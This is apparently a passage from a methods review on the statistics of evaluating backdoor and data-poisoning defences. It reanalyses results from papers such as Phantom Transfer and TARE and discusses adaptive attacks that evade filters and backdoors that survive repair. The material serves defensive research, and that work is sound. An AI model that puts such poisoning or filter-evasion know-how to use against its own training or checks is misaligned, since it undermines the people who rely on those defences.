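*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), which studies backdoors in models that handle both text and images, measures attack success over 1,000 outputs and gives no error bars for repeated training. It argues that 1,000 outputs give a stable signal and that the trends are consistent across architectures. A sample of that size keeps the sampling margin within about 3 percentage points, but it doesn't measure variation between training runs. The agreement between architectures is better evidence about that variation, though it is indirect.

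To measure this variation, Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 network and the BadNets attack, at a poison share of 0.5%. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. A single run may therefore be enough to estimate roughly how much a defence reduces clean accuracy, but still be a poor measure of how well it stops the attack. The fluctuations could be smaller in other settings, because the test covers one attack at a low poison share, where the backdoor may be barely strong enough to work.

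One recommendation is that every evaluation include repeated runs and report the mean with the standard deviation, the interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the results) and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient of variation is a poor choice for a good defence, because it can be large when the mean attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero. A defence with a mean ASR of 1% and a standard deviation of 1 point has a coefficient of 100%, while one with a mean ASR of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points has a coefficient of only 20%, even though the first is much more consistent in practice.

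For a defence that inspects finished models, each model is one trial. Abad and colleagues tested such defences on ten poisoned models. Even if a defence detects all ten, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its detection rate starts at 69%.

Trials can also have hidden dependence when they are questions instead of training runs. In the main test of *Cordon-MAS*, on a dataset of scientific claims, the attack succeeded on one of 50 questions (2.0%), which gives a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 10.5%. In a second test with 100 questions, a new random seed and a modified version of one component of the defence, the success rate was 26.5%. The interval covered only the uncertainty from choosing 50 questions. The seed, the modification or both had a much larger effect, but the results cannot show which was responsible because both changed at once.

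A bootstrap can include several sources of variation in one interval. The researcher draws a new sample from the existing results, with repeats allowed, recalculates the success rate, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated rates forms the interval. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026), which studies attacks on language models through their input, resamples both the attack runs and the 60 test items in each of 10,000 repetitions. For a backdoor test, a researcher would resample the training runs first and then the triggered pictures. The method still needs several training runs, because it cannot estimate variation that the data do not contain.

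### Testing both conditions on the same targets

A paired design reduces the number of trials needed by attacking the same targets with and without the defence. Differences in difficulty between targets then largely cancel out, because an easy target is easy in both conditions. McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse such pairs. In an invented example with 100 targets, the attack hits 50 without the defence and 40 with it.

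| | Attack succeeds with defence | Attack fails with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without defence | 38 | 12 |
| Attack fails without defence | 2 | 48 |

The test uses only the 14 targets whose outcomes differed between the two conditions, because the other 86 do not help to tell the conditions apart. If the defence did nothing, each of the 14 would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would be 0.013. Fisher's test on the totals of 50 and 40, which ignores the pairs, gives a p-value of about 0.20.

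Pairing helps only if outcomes on the same target are similar in the two conditions. If the same totals came from 30 targets hit only without the defence and 20 hit only with it, McNemar's test would also give about 0.20. Pairing also cannot make up for having very few trials. In the ten trials of Souri and colleagues, the attack succeeded seven times without the defence and four times with it. The most favourable pairing has three targets hit only without the defence and none hit only with it, which gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

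He's thesis compares false values that would loosen a building rule with false values that would tighten it. Exactly one of the two versions led to an error in 20 pairs, ten in each direction. This is no evidence that either direction is easier, but with so few informative pairs, the true share for either direction could lie anywhere between 27% and 73%.

Researchers pair data poisoning trials by keeping the target, the wrong label and the poisons the same in both. Using the same random seed as well helps less than it seems to, because once a filter removes some pictures, the software forms different batches and the two training runs soon diverge.

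### Average accuracy over a few seeds

Clean accuracy needs another method, because each training run gives a percentage instead of a success or a failure. For n runs with results z₁ to zₙ and mean z̄, *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), a study of a detector for malicious text, gives the usual formulas:

s = √( Σ (zᵣ − z̄)² / (n − 1) )

95% interval = z̄ ± t × s / √n

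The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. It is larger than 1.96 because the standard deviation s is estimated from only a few values. It is 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

Suppose a defended model reaches 91.2%, 90.6%, 91.5%, 90.9% and 90.8% over five seeds. The mean is 91.0%, the standard deviation s is 0.35 points, and the margin is 2.78 × 0.35 / √5 = 0.44 points, so the 95% interval runs from 90.6% to 91.4%. With only the first three seeds, it would have run from 90.0% to 92.2%. Many papers print the mean plus or minus the standard deviation, which readers could mistake for a 95% interval. The 95% interval is about a quarter wider with five seeds and two and a half times as wide with three.

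The same formula works for the ASR of a backdoor if each training run supplies one value, though it becomes unreliable when most values are close to 0% or 100%. The larger problem is that ASR varies widely between seeds, with a spread of 10 to 31 points in the stress tests of *When Does Trust Help?*. With a standard deviation of 20 points, six seeds give a margin of 21 points on each side of the mean.

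That paper also shows that results from three seeds can be unreliable. Its pilot study found a large and statistically significant difference between defences on one dataset, but the difference was no longer significant with six seeds (p = 0.20). In another test, the ASR against a defence called RepGuard rose from 36% with three seeds to 48% with six. If the six include the original three, the new ones averaged about 60%.

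Small samples can also make an interval too narrow. *TARE* measures how a defence changes the accuracy of a twin model that was never poisoned. For one combination, the average change over five seeds was −2.03 points, with an interval from −2.28 to −1.77. Over eleven seeds it was −2.08, with an interval from −2.40 to −1.76. The interval became wider probably because the first five seeds happened to give unusually similar results.

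### A reanalysis of 96 training runs

*Phantom Transfer* tests an attack that makes language models favour one of four subjects: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Each model answers 50 questions, such as requests to name a favourite, and its ASR is the share it answers with the attacker's subject. Four models, four subjects and six treatments of the training data give 96 runs, or 16 for each treatment. On clean data, the average ASR is 0.25%.

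One treatment is a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. Two filters look for unusually frequent words, and two use a language model to judge whether examples are suspicious. Each pair has a basic version and an "oracle" version with extra information about the attack. The last treatment has a language model paraphrase every response.

The paper gives the mean and variance of the ASR for each treatment and concludes that none of them brings it down to the level of clean data. That is clearly right. The variances also allow a comparison between treatments. For the control, the mean is 0.557 and the variance 0.043. For paraphrasing, they are 0.359 and 0.029. The difference is 0.198, and its standard error is

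√( 0.043/16 + 0.029/16 ) = 0.067

The difference is almost three standard errors, so paraphrasing probably weakens the attack. For the basic judge, with a mean of 0.533 and a variance of 0.049, the difference is 0.024 and the standard error is 0.076, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This calculation treats each treatment's 16 runs as independent of the other treatments' runs, although every treatment was tested on the same 16 combinations of model and subject. Most of the variance comes from differences between these combinations. The paper lists the result of every run, so we can calculate each treatment's 16 differences from the control and apply the t interval to them. The table gives reductions in percentage points.

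| Treatment | Mean ASR | Reduction from control | 95% interval, unpaired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic word filter | 51.6% | 4.1 | −13 to 21 | −2 to 10 |
| Oracle word filter | 52.8% | 2.9 | −13 to 19 | −3 to 8 |
| Basic judge | 53.3% | 2.4 | −13 to 18 | −3 to 8 |
| Oracle judge | 47.7% | 8.0 | −7 to 23 | 4 to 12 |
| Paraphrasing | 35.9% | 19.8 | 6 to 33 | 11 to 28 |

Pairing makes every interval much narrower. Paraphrasing lowered the ASR in 15 of the 16 combinations. It removed more than a third of the attack's success, although the paper calls the reductions marginal. It still doesn't eliminate the attack, since the remaining ASR is more than 100 times the rate on clean data.

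The oracle judge now seems to have a small effect too, but that depends on the baseline. In the corresponding 16 untreated runs, the mean ASR was 50.7%, five points lower than in the control. Removing examples at random should not strengthen an attack, so this gap is probably noise. Compared with the untreated runs, the oracle judge lowers the ASR by only 3 points, about one standard error. Paraphrasing lowers it by 15 points, with a paired interval from 4 to 26, so that result holds with either baseline.

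Both calculations treat the 16 combinations as independent, but they are not entirely so, because four models share each subject and probably each treated dataset. A stricter analysis averages the four models' results for each subject, leaving one difference per subject. Paraphrasing then lowers the ASR, relative to the control, by 22.5 points for Catholicism, 32 for Reagan, 20 for Stalin and 4.5 for the United Kingdom. The interval from these four values runs from 2 to 38 points, which barely excludes zero, and four arbitrarily chosen subjects are weak evidence of how well paraphrasing would work for others.

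The basic judge's paired interval allows a reduction of up to 8 points, so the result does not prove that the judge is useless. *TARE* similarly describes a lack of difference in its own data at five seeds as a failure to reject the null hypothesis, and notes that a claim of no change would need an equivalence bound. To make such a claim, a researcher states the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points, and shows that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. The basic judge's interval is too wide to meet a 5-point limit.

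### Many comparisons, and decisions made in advance

At a 5% significance threshold, about one in 20 tests of useless defences will wrongly show an effect. The chance of at least one such false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Testing 16 defences against five attacks makes 80 comparisons, and about four of them would be significant by chance even if none of the defences worked.

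The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The five paired comparisons with the control in *Phantom Transfer* give p-values of roughly 0.0002, 0.001, 0.14, 0.29 and 0.35, and the first three thresholds are 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.017. The comparisons for paraphrasing and the oracle judge are significant, and the method stops at the basic word filter because 0.14 is above 0.017. The correction accounts only for chance among these five tests, not for the doubtful baseline.

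A correction for multiple tests works only if the researcher counts every test they ran, including those that produced nothing useful. This is one reason to write down the hypotheses, tests and thresholds before collecting data. For example, He registered ten hypotheses before the first attack run and applied Holm's method to the seven main tests. One registered hypothesis was that poisoned text would succeed on more than 10% of questions. The poisoned text succeeded on 33 of 150 (22%, p ≈ 0.00001). Because the 10% limit was fixed in advance, He could not have chosen it to suit the result.

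Registration also makes failures visible. He had predicted that poisoning the system's graph of linked facts would work better than poisoning its text, but it succeeded on only 22 questions. *TARE* lists its predictions with the probabilities assigned beforehand and marks those that failed. One prediction with a stated probability of 85% was wrong. Another proved untestable and counts as a failure.

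The plan should also state the number of trials. If a researcher tests a useless defence after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% instead of 5%. Adding seeds to a disappointing pilot also raises this chance if the researcher would have stopped after a good one. *When Does Trust Help?* avoids this problem by requiring six seeds for all its main results, including those that already looked convincing with three.

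## Whether a result survives a different attack or setting

More trials give a more precise success rate, but only for the attack, network and training recipe tested. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the clean-label backdoor 100 times under conditions close to the original ones. It succeeded 86 times, which gives a Wilson interval from 78% to 91%. When they switched to a standard training recipe, it succeeded once in 100 trials. The interval does not account for this drop because it covers only chance variation within one set-up.

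### Training recipe and architecture

Schwarzschild and colleagues started from each attack's original set-up and changed one aspect at a time. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after three of these changes, with no defence in place. "Same" means the original set-up already had that feature.

| Attack | Original set-up | Standard training recipe | ResNet-18 as the victim | Architecture unknown to the attacker |
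|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% (same) | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 86% (same) |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 2% |

The standard recipe rescales the pixel values of each colour channel (normalisation) and randomly crops and flips the pictures (augmentation). It also updates the network's parameters with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for image networks, instead of Adam, which two of the original papers used.

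The original hidden-trigger set-up already included normalisation and SGD, so augmentation alone must explain why the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 11%. Augmentation also raised that network's clean accuracy from 77% to 84%, which is a good reason to use it even if nobody is poisoning the data.

The paper also claims that SGD makes networks much harder to poison, but its evidence is mixed. With normalisation and augmentation in both cases, Convex Polytope succeeded in 37% of trials with Adam and 12% with SGD, while Feature Collision succeeded in 42% and 51%. (The main text gives 19.09% for Convex Polytope with SGD. The 12% in the appendix is more credible, because 100 trials can only give a whole-number percentage.)

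A change of setting can also help the attacker. When the victim's network had been trained on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10, Convex Polytope's ASR rose from 88% to 100%, while Feature Collision's fell to 16%. An attacker can prepare for an unknown architecture by making the poisons with several networks. With 250 poisons in the transfer-learning benchmark, this raised Feature Collision's ASR on unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69%.

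Changes like these can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a researcher tests a new filter against the clean-label backdoor, trains with the standard recipe and measures an ASR of 1%. A filter that did nothing would also have given 1%, but compared with the published 86%, the new filter seems to have stopped almost every attack.

The undefended ASR therefore has to come from the same dataset, network and recipe as the defended one. Abad and colleagues found that many papers on backdoor defences omit the undefended figure. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), which presents a defence called HARVEY, reports it separately for each architecture. Without a defence, BadNets succeeded on at least 99.6% of triggered inputs with all three networks in the paper's cross-architecture test.

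Some researchers require a minimum ASR before the defence is applied. *TARE*, for example, uses results from a poisoned model only if this ASR is at least 90%. This threshold suits backdoors but would exclude most targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch. A weak attack can also make a detector look worse than it is. Two of the five attacks that Abad and colleagues tested barely worked on MNIST, so a detector that raised no alarm there had missed very little.

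### Defences on other datasets and networks

How well a defence works also depends on the setting. *TARE* repaired networks by fine-tuning them on clean data after a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. With BackdoorBench's code, the ASR after repair was 1.5%, and all 11 runs met the 5% limit for a successful repair. In the paper's own set-up, the ASR was 37%, and only one run in eight met the limit. The two set-ups used closely related networks and the same defence settings, but different shares of poisoned data.

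The survey by Abad and colleagues shows that researchers rarely look for such differences. Most papers on backdoor defences use three datasets and one to three types of network, usually including some version of ResNet. The survey's conclusion gives the 73% mentioned earlier for MNIST or CIFAR-10 as the share of papers that use *only* those two datasets, which is hard to reconcile with most papers using three. The defences chosen for comparison are as old as the attacks, and the most recent of the five most popular defences dates from 2021.

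The survey's own experiments show why defences should be tested on a wider range of datasets. PDB was among the best defences on MNIST, with about 99% clean accuracy and an ASR below 10%, but it did not finish within the time limit on ImageNet-1K. Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, even though it had ruined the models on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset.

Changing the network had large effects too. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace lowered the average ASR to about 7% with the convolutional network DenseNet-121, but only to about 51% with the vision transformer. Some defences failed even against simple attacks. Compatibility Clustering, a filter applied before training, left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8%.

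The problem also arises in federated learning, where many parties train a shared model without pooling their data. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning in this setting. About 30% tested only on MNIST, which is hard to poison even without a defence, and 40% used simplistic attacks. They re-evaluated three published defences and concluded that such choices had led researchers to misjudge robustness. However, the attackers in their study alter the updates sent to the shared model, which gives them more power than corrupting training data would.

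*MUBox* (2025) tested methods that make a trained model "unlearn" chosen examples without retraining it from scratch. It assumed that the owner had already identified every poisoned example, which favours the defence. Even so, one method could no longer maintain test accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the number of mislabelled examples to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

Some recent papers test more widely. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) tests its defence against ten backdoor attacks, four of them clean-label, and includes ImageNet-1K and vision transformers in its additional experiments. This covers much of what Abad and colleagues ask for. But all ten attacks follow their published code, so the results don't show how the defence would do against an attack designed to beat it.

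### When the setting changes the apparent cost

The training recipe can also change how much a defence seems to reduce accuracy. *TARE* traced one such case to a few lines of configuration in BackdoorBench. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller steps, which raises a network's accuracy. For three of the benchmark's attacks, the first reduction in step size was scheduled for epoch 100, when training stops, so it never took effect and the networks were less accurate than they could have been.

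A defence that fine-tunes such a network completes its training, and so seems to improve it. To check this explanation, the researchers swapped the training schedules of two attacks, WaNet and BadNets. They then applied three defences to networks trained with the same recipe but almost no poison (at most ten images). Positive numbers in the table are losses of accuracy.

| Recipe | With reductions in step size | Without reductions |
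|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.78 points lost | 1.84 points gained |
| BadNets | 0.50 points lost | 2.08 points gained |

Whether the defences appeared to reduce accuracy depended on the schedule, regardless of which attack's recipe the network used. Swapping the schedules gave strong evidence that they caused the difference. The researchers also read 48 defence papers that cite the benchmark and found two that rely on the affected results to claim no loss of accuracy. That count is approximate because only one person classified the papers.

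### A score for consistency

Abad and colleagues propose a single number for how well a defence carries over to other datasets, the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experiment, such as one attack on one architecture at one poison share, it measures how far the ASR on each dataset lies from the average over all the datasets:

MADS = (1 / EK) Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ|

E is the number of experiments, K is the number of datasets, ASRₑ,ᵢ is the ASR in experiment e on dataset i, and μₑ is experiment e's average ASR over the K datasets. A low score means that the ASR is similar across the datasets.

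The score doesn't measure how high the attack success rate is or whether the model still works. The invented results below are for one experiment on three datasets.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | MADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works everywhere | 5% | 10% | 15% | 3.3 points |
| Fails on the hardest dataset | 5% | 10% | 60% | 23.3 points |
| Does nothing | 98% | 97% | 99% | 0.7 points |
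| Ruins every model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The second defence has an average ASR of 25%, so the three distances are 20, 15 and 35 points, and their average is 23.3. This score correctly marks the defence as unreliable. But both worthless defences score better than the good one, and the defence that ruins every model gets a perfect score if the ruined models do not answer with the attacker's label.

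In practice, Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero, but Abad and colleagues found that the first two had reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing on ImageNet-1K. PDB had no usable results there, so its score presumably reflects only the other two datasets.

Differences between attacks also affect the score, even when the defence did not cause them. If an attack fails on MNIST but succeeds on CIFAR-100 with no defence, a defence that does nothing will look inconsistent. Researchers can avoid these problems by reporting the defended ASR, undefended ASR and clean accuracy for each dataset. As a summary, the result on the worst dataset is more useful to an owner than the spread across datasets.

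### Default or tuned settings

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they concede probably made several defences look worse than they are. They call this the only fair and realistic choice, but an owner whose model was right 3% of the time would try other settings before using it.

Tuning can also make a defence look better than it is. A network's owner usually cannot measure the ASR, because they do not know the trigger or whether there is one. ANP disables suspicious parts of a network according to a threshold, but BackdoorBench chose that threshold by looking at the ASR on the test set. When *TARE* chose it without that information, ANP's loss of accuracy on unpoisoned networks rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

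A defence's results also depend on how much clean data the defender has. *TARE* reports that Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of the network and then retrains it, reduced accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Results from papers that assume different amounts are therefore not comparable.

In a fair test, researchers tune each defence on the new dataset with the same effort, using only what a real owner would have. An owner can usually measure clean accuracy on trusted pictures, so researchers can use the allowance for lost accuracy described earlier to choose the settings. Also reporting the result with default settings shows how much the defence depends on tuning.

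### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence can also fail in the setting where it was developed if the attack changes. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, using filters that remove unusual training examples. Their main tests used two datasets, Enron emails labelled as spam or not and IMDB film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The model was a linear support vector machine, and the attack was indiscriminate.

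The attacker could add poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. The defender then discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The five filters defined "unusual" differently. Two measured an example's distance from the centre of its class, and a third measured its distance from its nearest neighbours. The fourth removed examples that a model trained on all the data fitted poorly, and the fifth removed those that departed from the main patterns of variation in the data.

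Koh and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. They accepted that a real attacker may know less, but argued that a defence should work even against one who knows all three. The attacker did not know which of the five filters the defender would use, so the poisons had to get past all of them. The researchers ran the filters separately and scored each attack by its result against the filter that limited the damage most.

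All five filters had stopped the earlier attacks, but the new attacks raised test error from 3% to 24% on Enron and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. On Enron's 1,035 test emails, that is an increase from about 30 mistakes to about 250. When an attack on Enron was changed to take the fourth filter into account, the test error it caused against that filter rose from 10.0% to about 24%.

The filters failed because they flag examples that stand out, and an attacker can coordinate the poisoned examples so that none stands out. Koh and colleagues concluded that such filters are better suited to independent errors, such as faulty measurements, than to deliberate poisoning.

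The damage from their attacks also depended on the data and on what the attacker knew. When the attacker did not know the test set, the error caused by the three new attacks on Enron fell from 18.3% to 10.9%, from 22.6% to 16.5% and from 23.7% to 19.0%. The fourth filter became much more effective when the defender used a different training procedure from the one the attacker expected. The attacks also did less damage on two other datasets, for which earlier research had proved limits on the damage under two of the filters. The results still refute a general claim that these filters make linear classifiers safe.

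*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) presents an attack on models that predict a number instead of a class. The attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence, and tries to avoid detection by defences in general. The attack got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

For language models, *Phantom Transfer* shows that how well filtering works can depend on the attacker's goal. With OLMo-2, the basic word filter left an ASR of 10% when the attack promoted Stalin, compared with 35% in the random-removal control. When the attack promoted Catholicism, the ASR was 54% with the filter and 64% in the control. However, the oracle version of the filter left an ASR of 39% for Stalin, and each figure comes from a single training run, so the basic version's apparent success may have been luck.

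### What an adaptive test requires

An adaptive test checks whether an attack can succeed by violating the assumption behind the defence. The tester states what the attacker knows, designs an attack with that knowledge, and confirms that it works on an undefended model before running it against the complete defence. Without that confirmation, a low ASR could simply mean that the attack is weak.

He followed this procedure for poisoned building rules, with one adaptive attack for each of the defence's three layers. None did better than the ordinary attack, even on the undefended system. One did significantly worse, but mainly because it produced no poison for 40 of its 72 targets. On the other 32, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.50). As He points out, the poor result is not evidence about the defence. In a later test with only one layer switched on, two of the three attacks were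 run on a system without the layer they were designed to evade, so only the third was a real adaptive test.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) reports a more informative test, on models that summarise text. The defence filters the training data and separately checks the finished model. When the poisons were designed to be harder to separate from clean examples, the filter caught 73.8% of them, down from 90.4%, which left 2.7 times as many in the data. The model check still detected every poisoned model, although the average score of 8.1 was not far above the alarm threshold of 7.5. A second adaptive attack, aimed at the model check, also failed to evade it. The paper concludes that at least one part of the defence always remains effective, but an attack optimised against both parts at once would be a harder test of that claim.

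In the survey by Abad and colleagues, about 67% of the defence papers at security conferences and 55% of those at AI conferences consider an adaptive attacker, but these figures do not show how good the tests were. The main objection to adaptive testing is that its result depends on the tester's skill. Koh and colleagues ran three attacks with the same knowledge against the same filters, but the resulting error on Enron ranged from 18.3% to 23.7%. The slowest attack took 286 minutes to reach 17% error, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A tester who ran only the slowest for an hour would have thought the filters much stronger.

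This also makes adaptive results hard to compare. If the ASR is 10% against one defence and 40% against another, the second may only have had a better tester. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* uses one attack for all defences. This makes the comparison fairer, but the paper acknowledges that such an attack may be weaker than one tailored to each defence.

Researchers can report results for both standard and adaptive attacks. If they publish the adaptive attack and describe how much effort went into it, others can improve it or try it on similar defences. Ideally, someone other than the defence's inventors should run the test.

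### Other triggers after a repair

A low ASR after a repair may apply only to the tested trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) planted backdoors in two types of network with four common attacks, then applied published defences. Patterns other than the original trigger could still produce the attacker's label. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that traces of a backdoor can survive a repair that brings the ASR close to zero, and that an attacker may be able to reactivate them. This matters most when the owner passes the repaired model on to others for further training.

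Tests for such traces also need a no-attack baseline. Small, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make even an unpoisoned network misclassify it, so finding another pattern that works does not by itself prove that part of the backdoor remains. A researcher can run the same search on a clean network with the same architecture and training recipe. If it is much easier to get the attacker's label from the repaired network than from the clean one, the repair has probably disabled the tested trigger without removing the backdoor.
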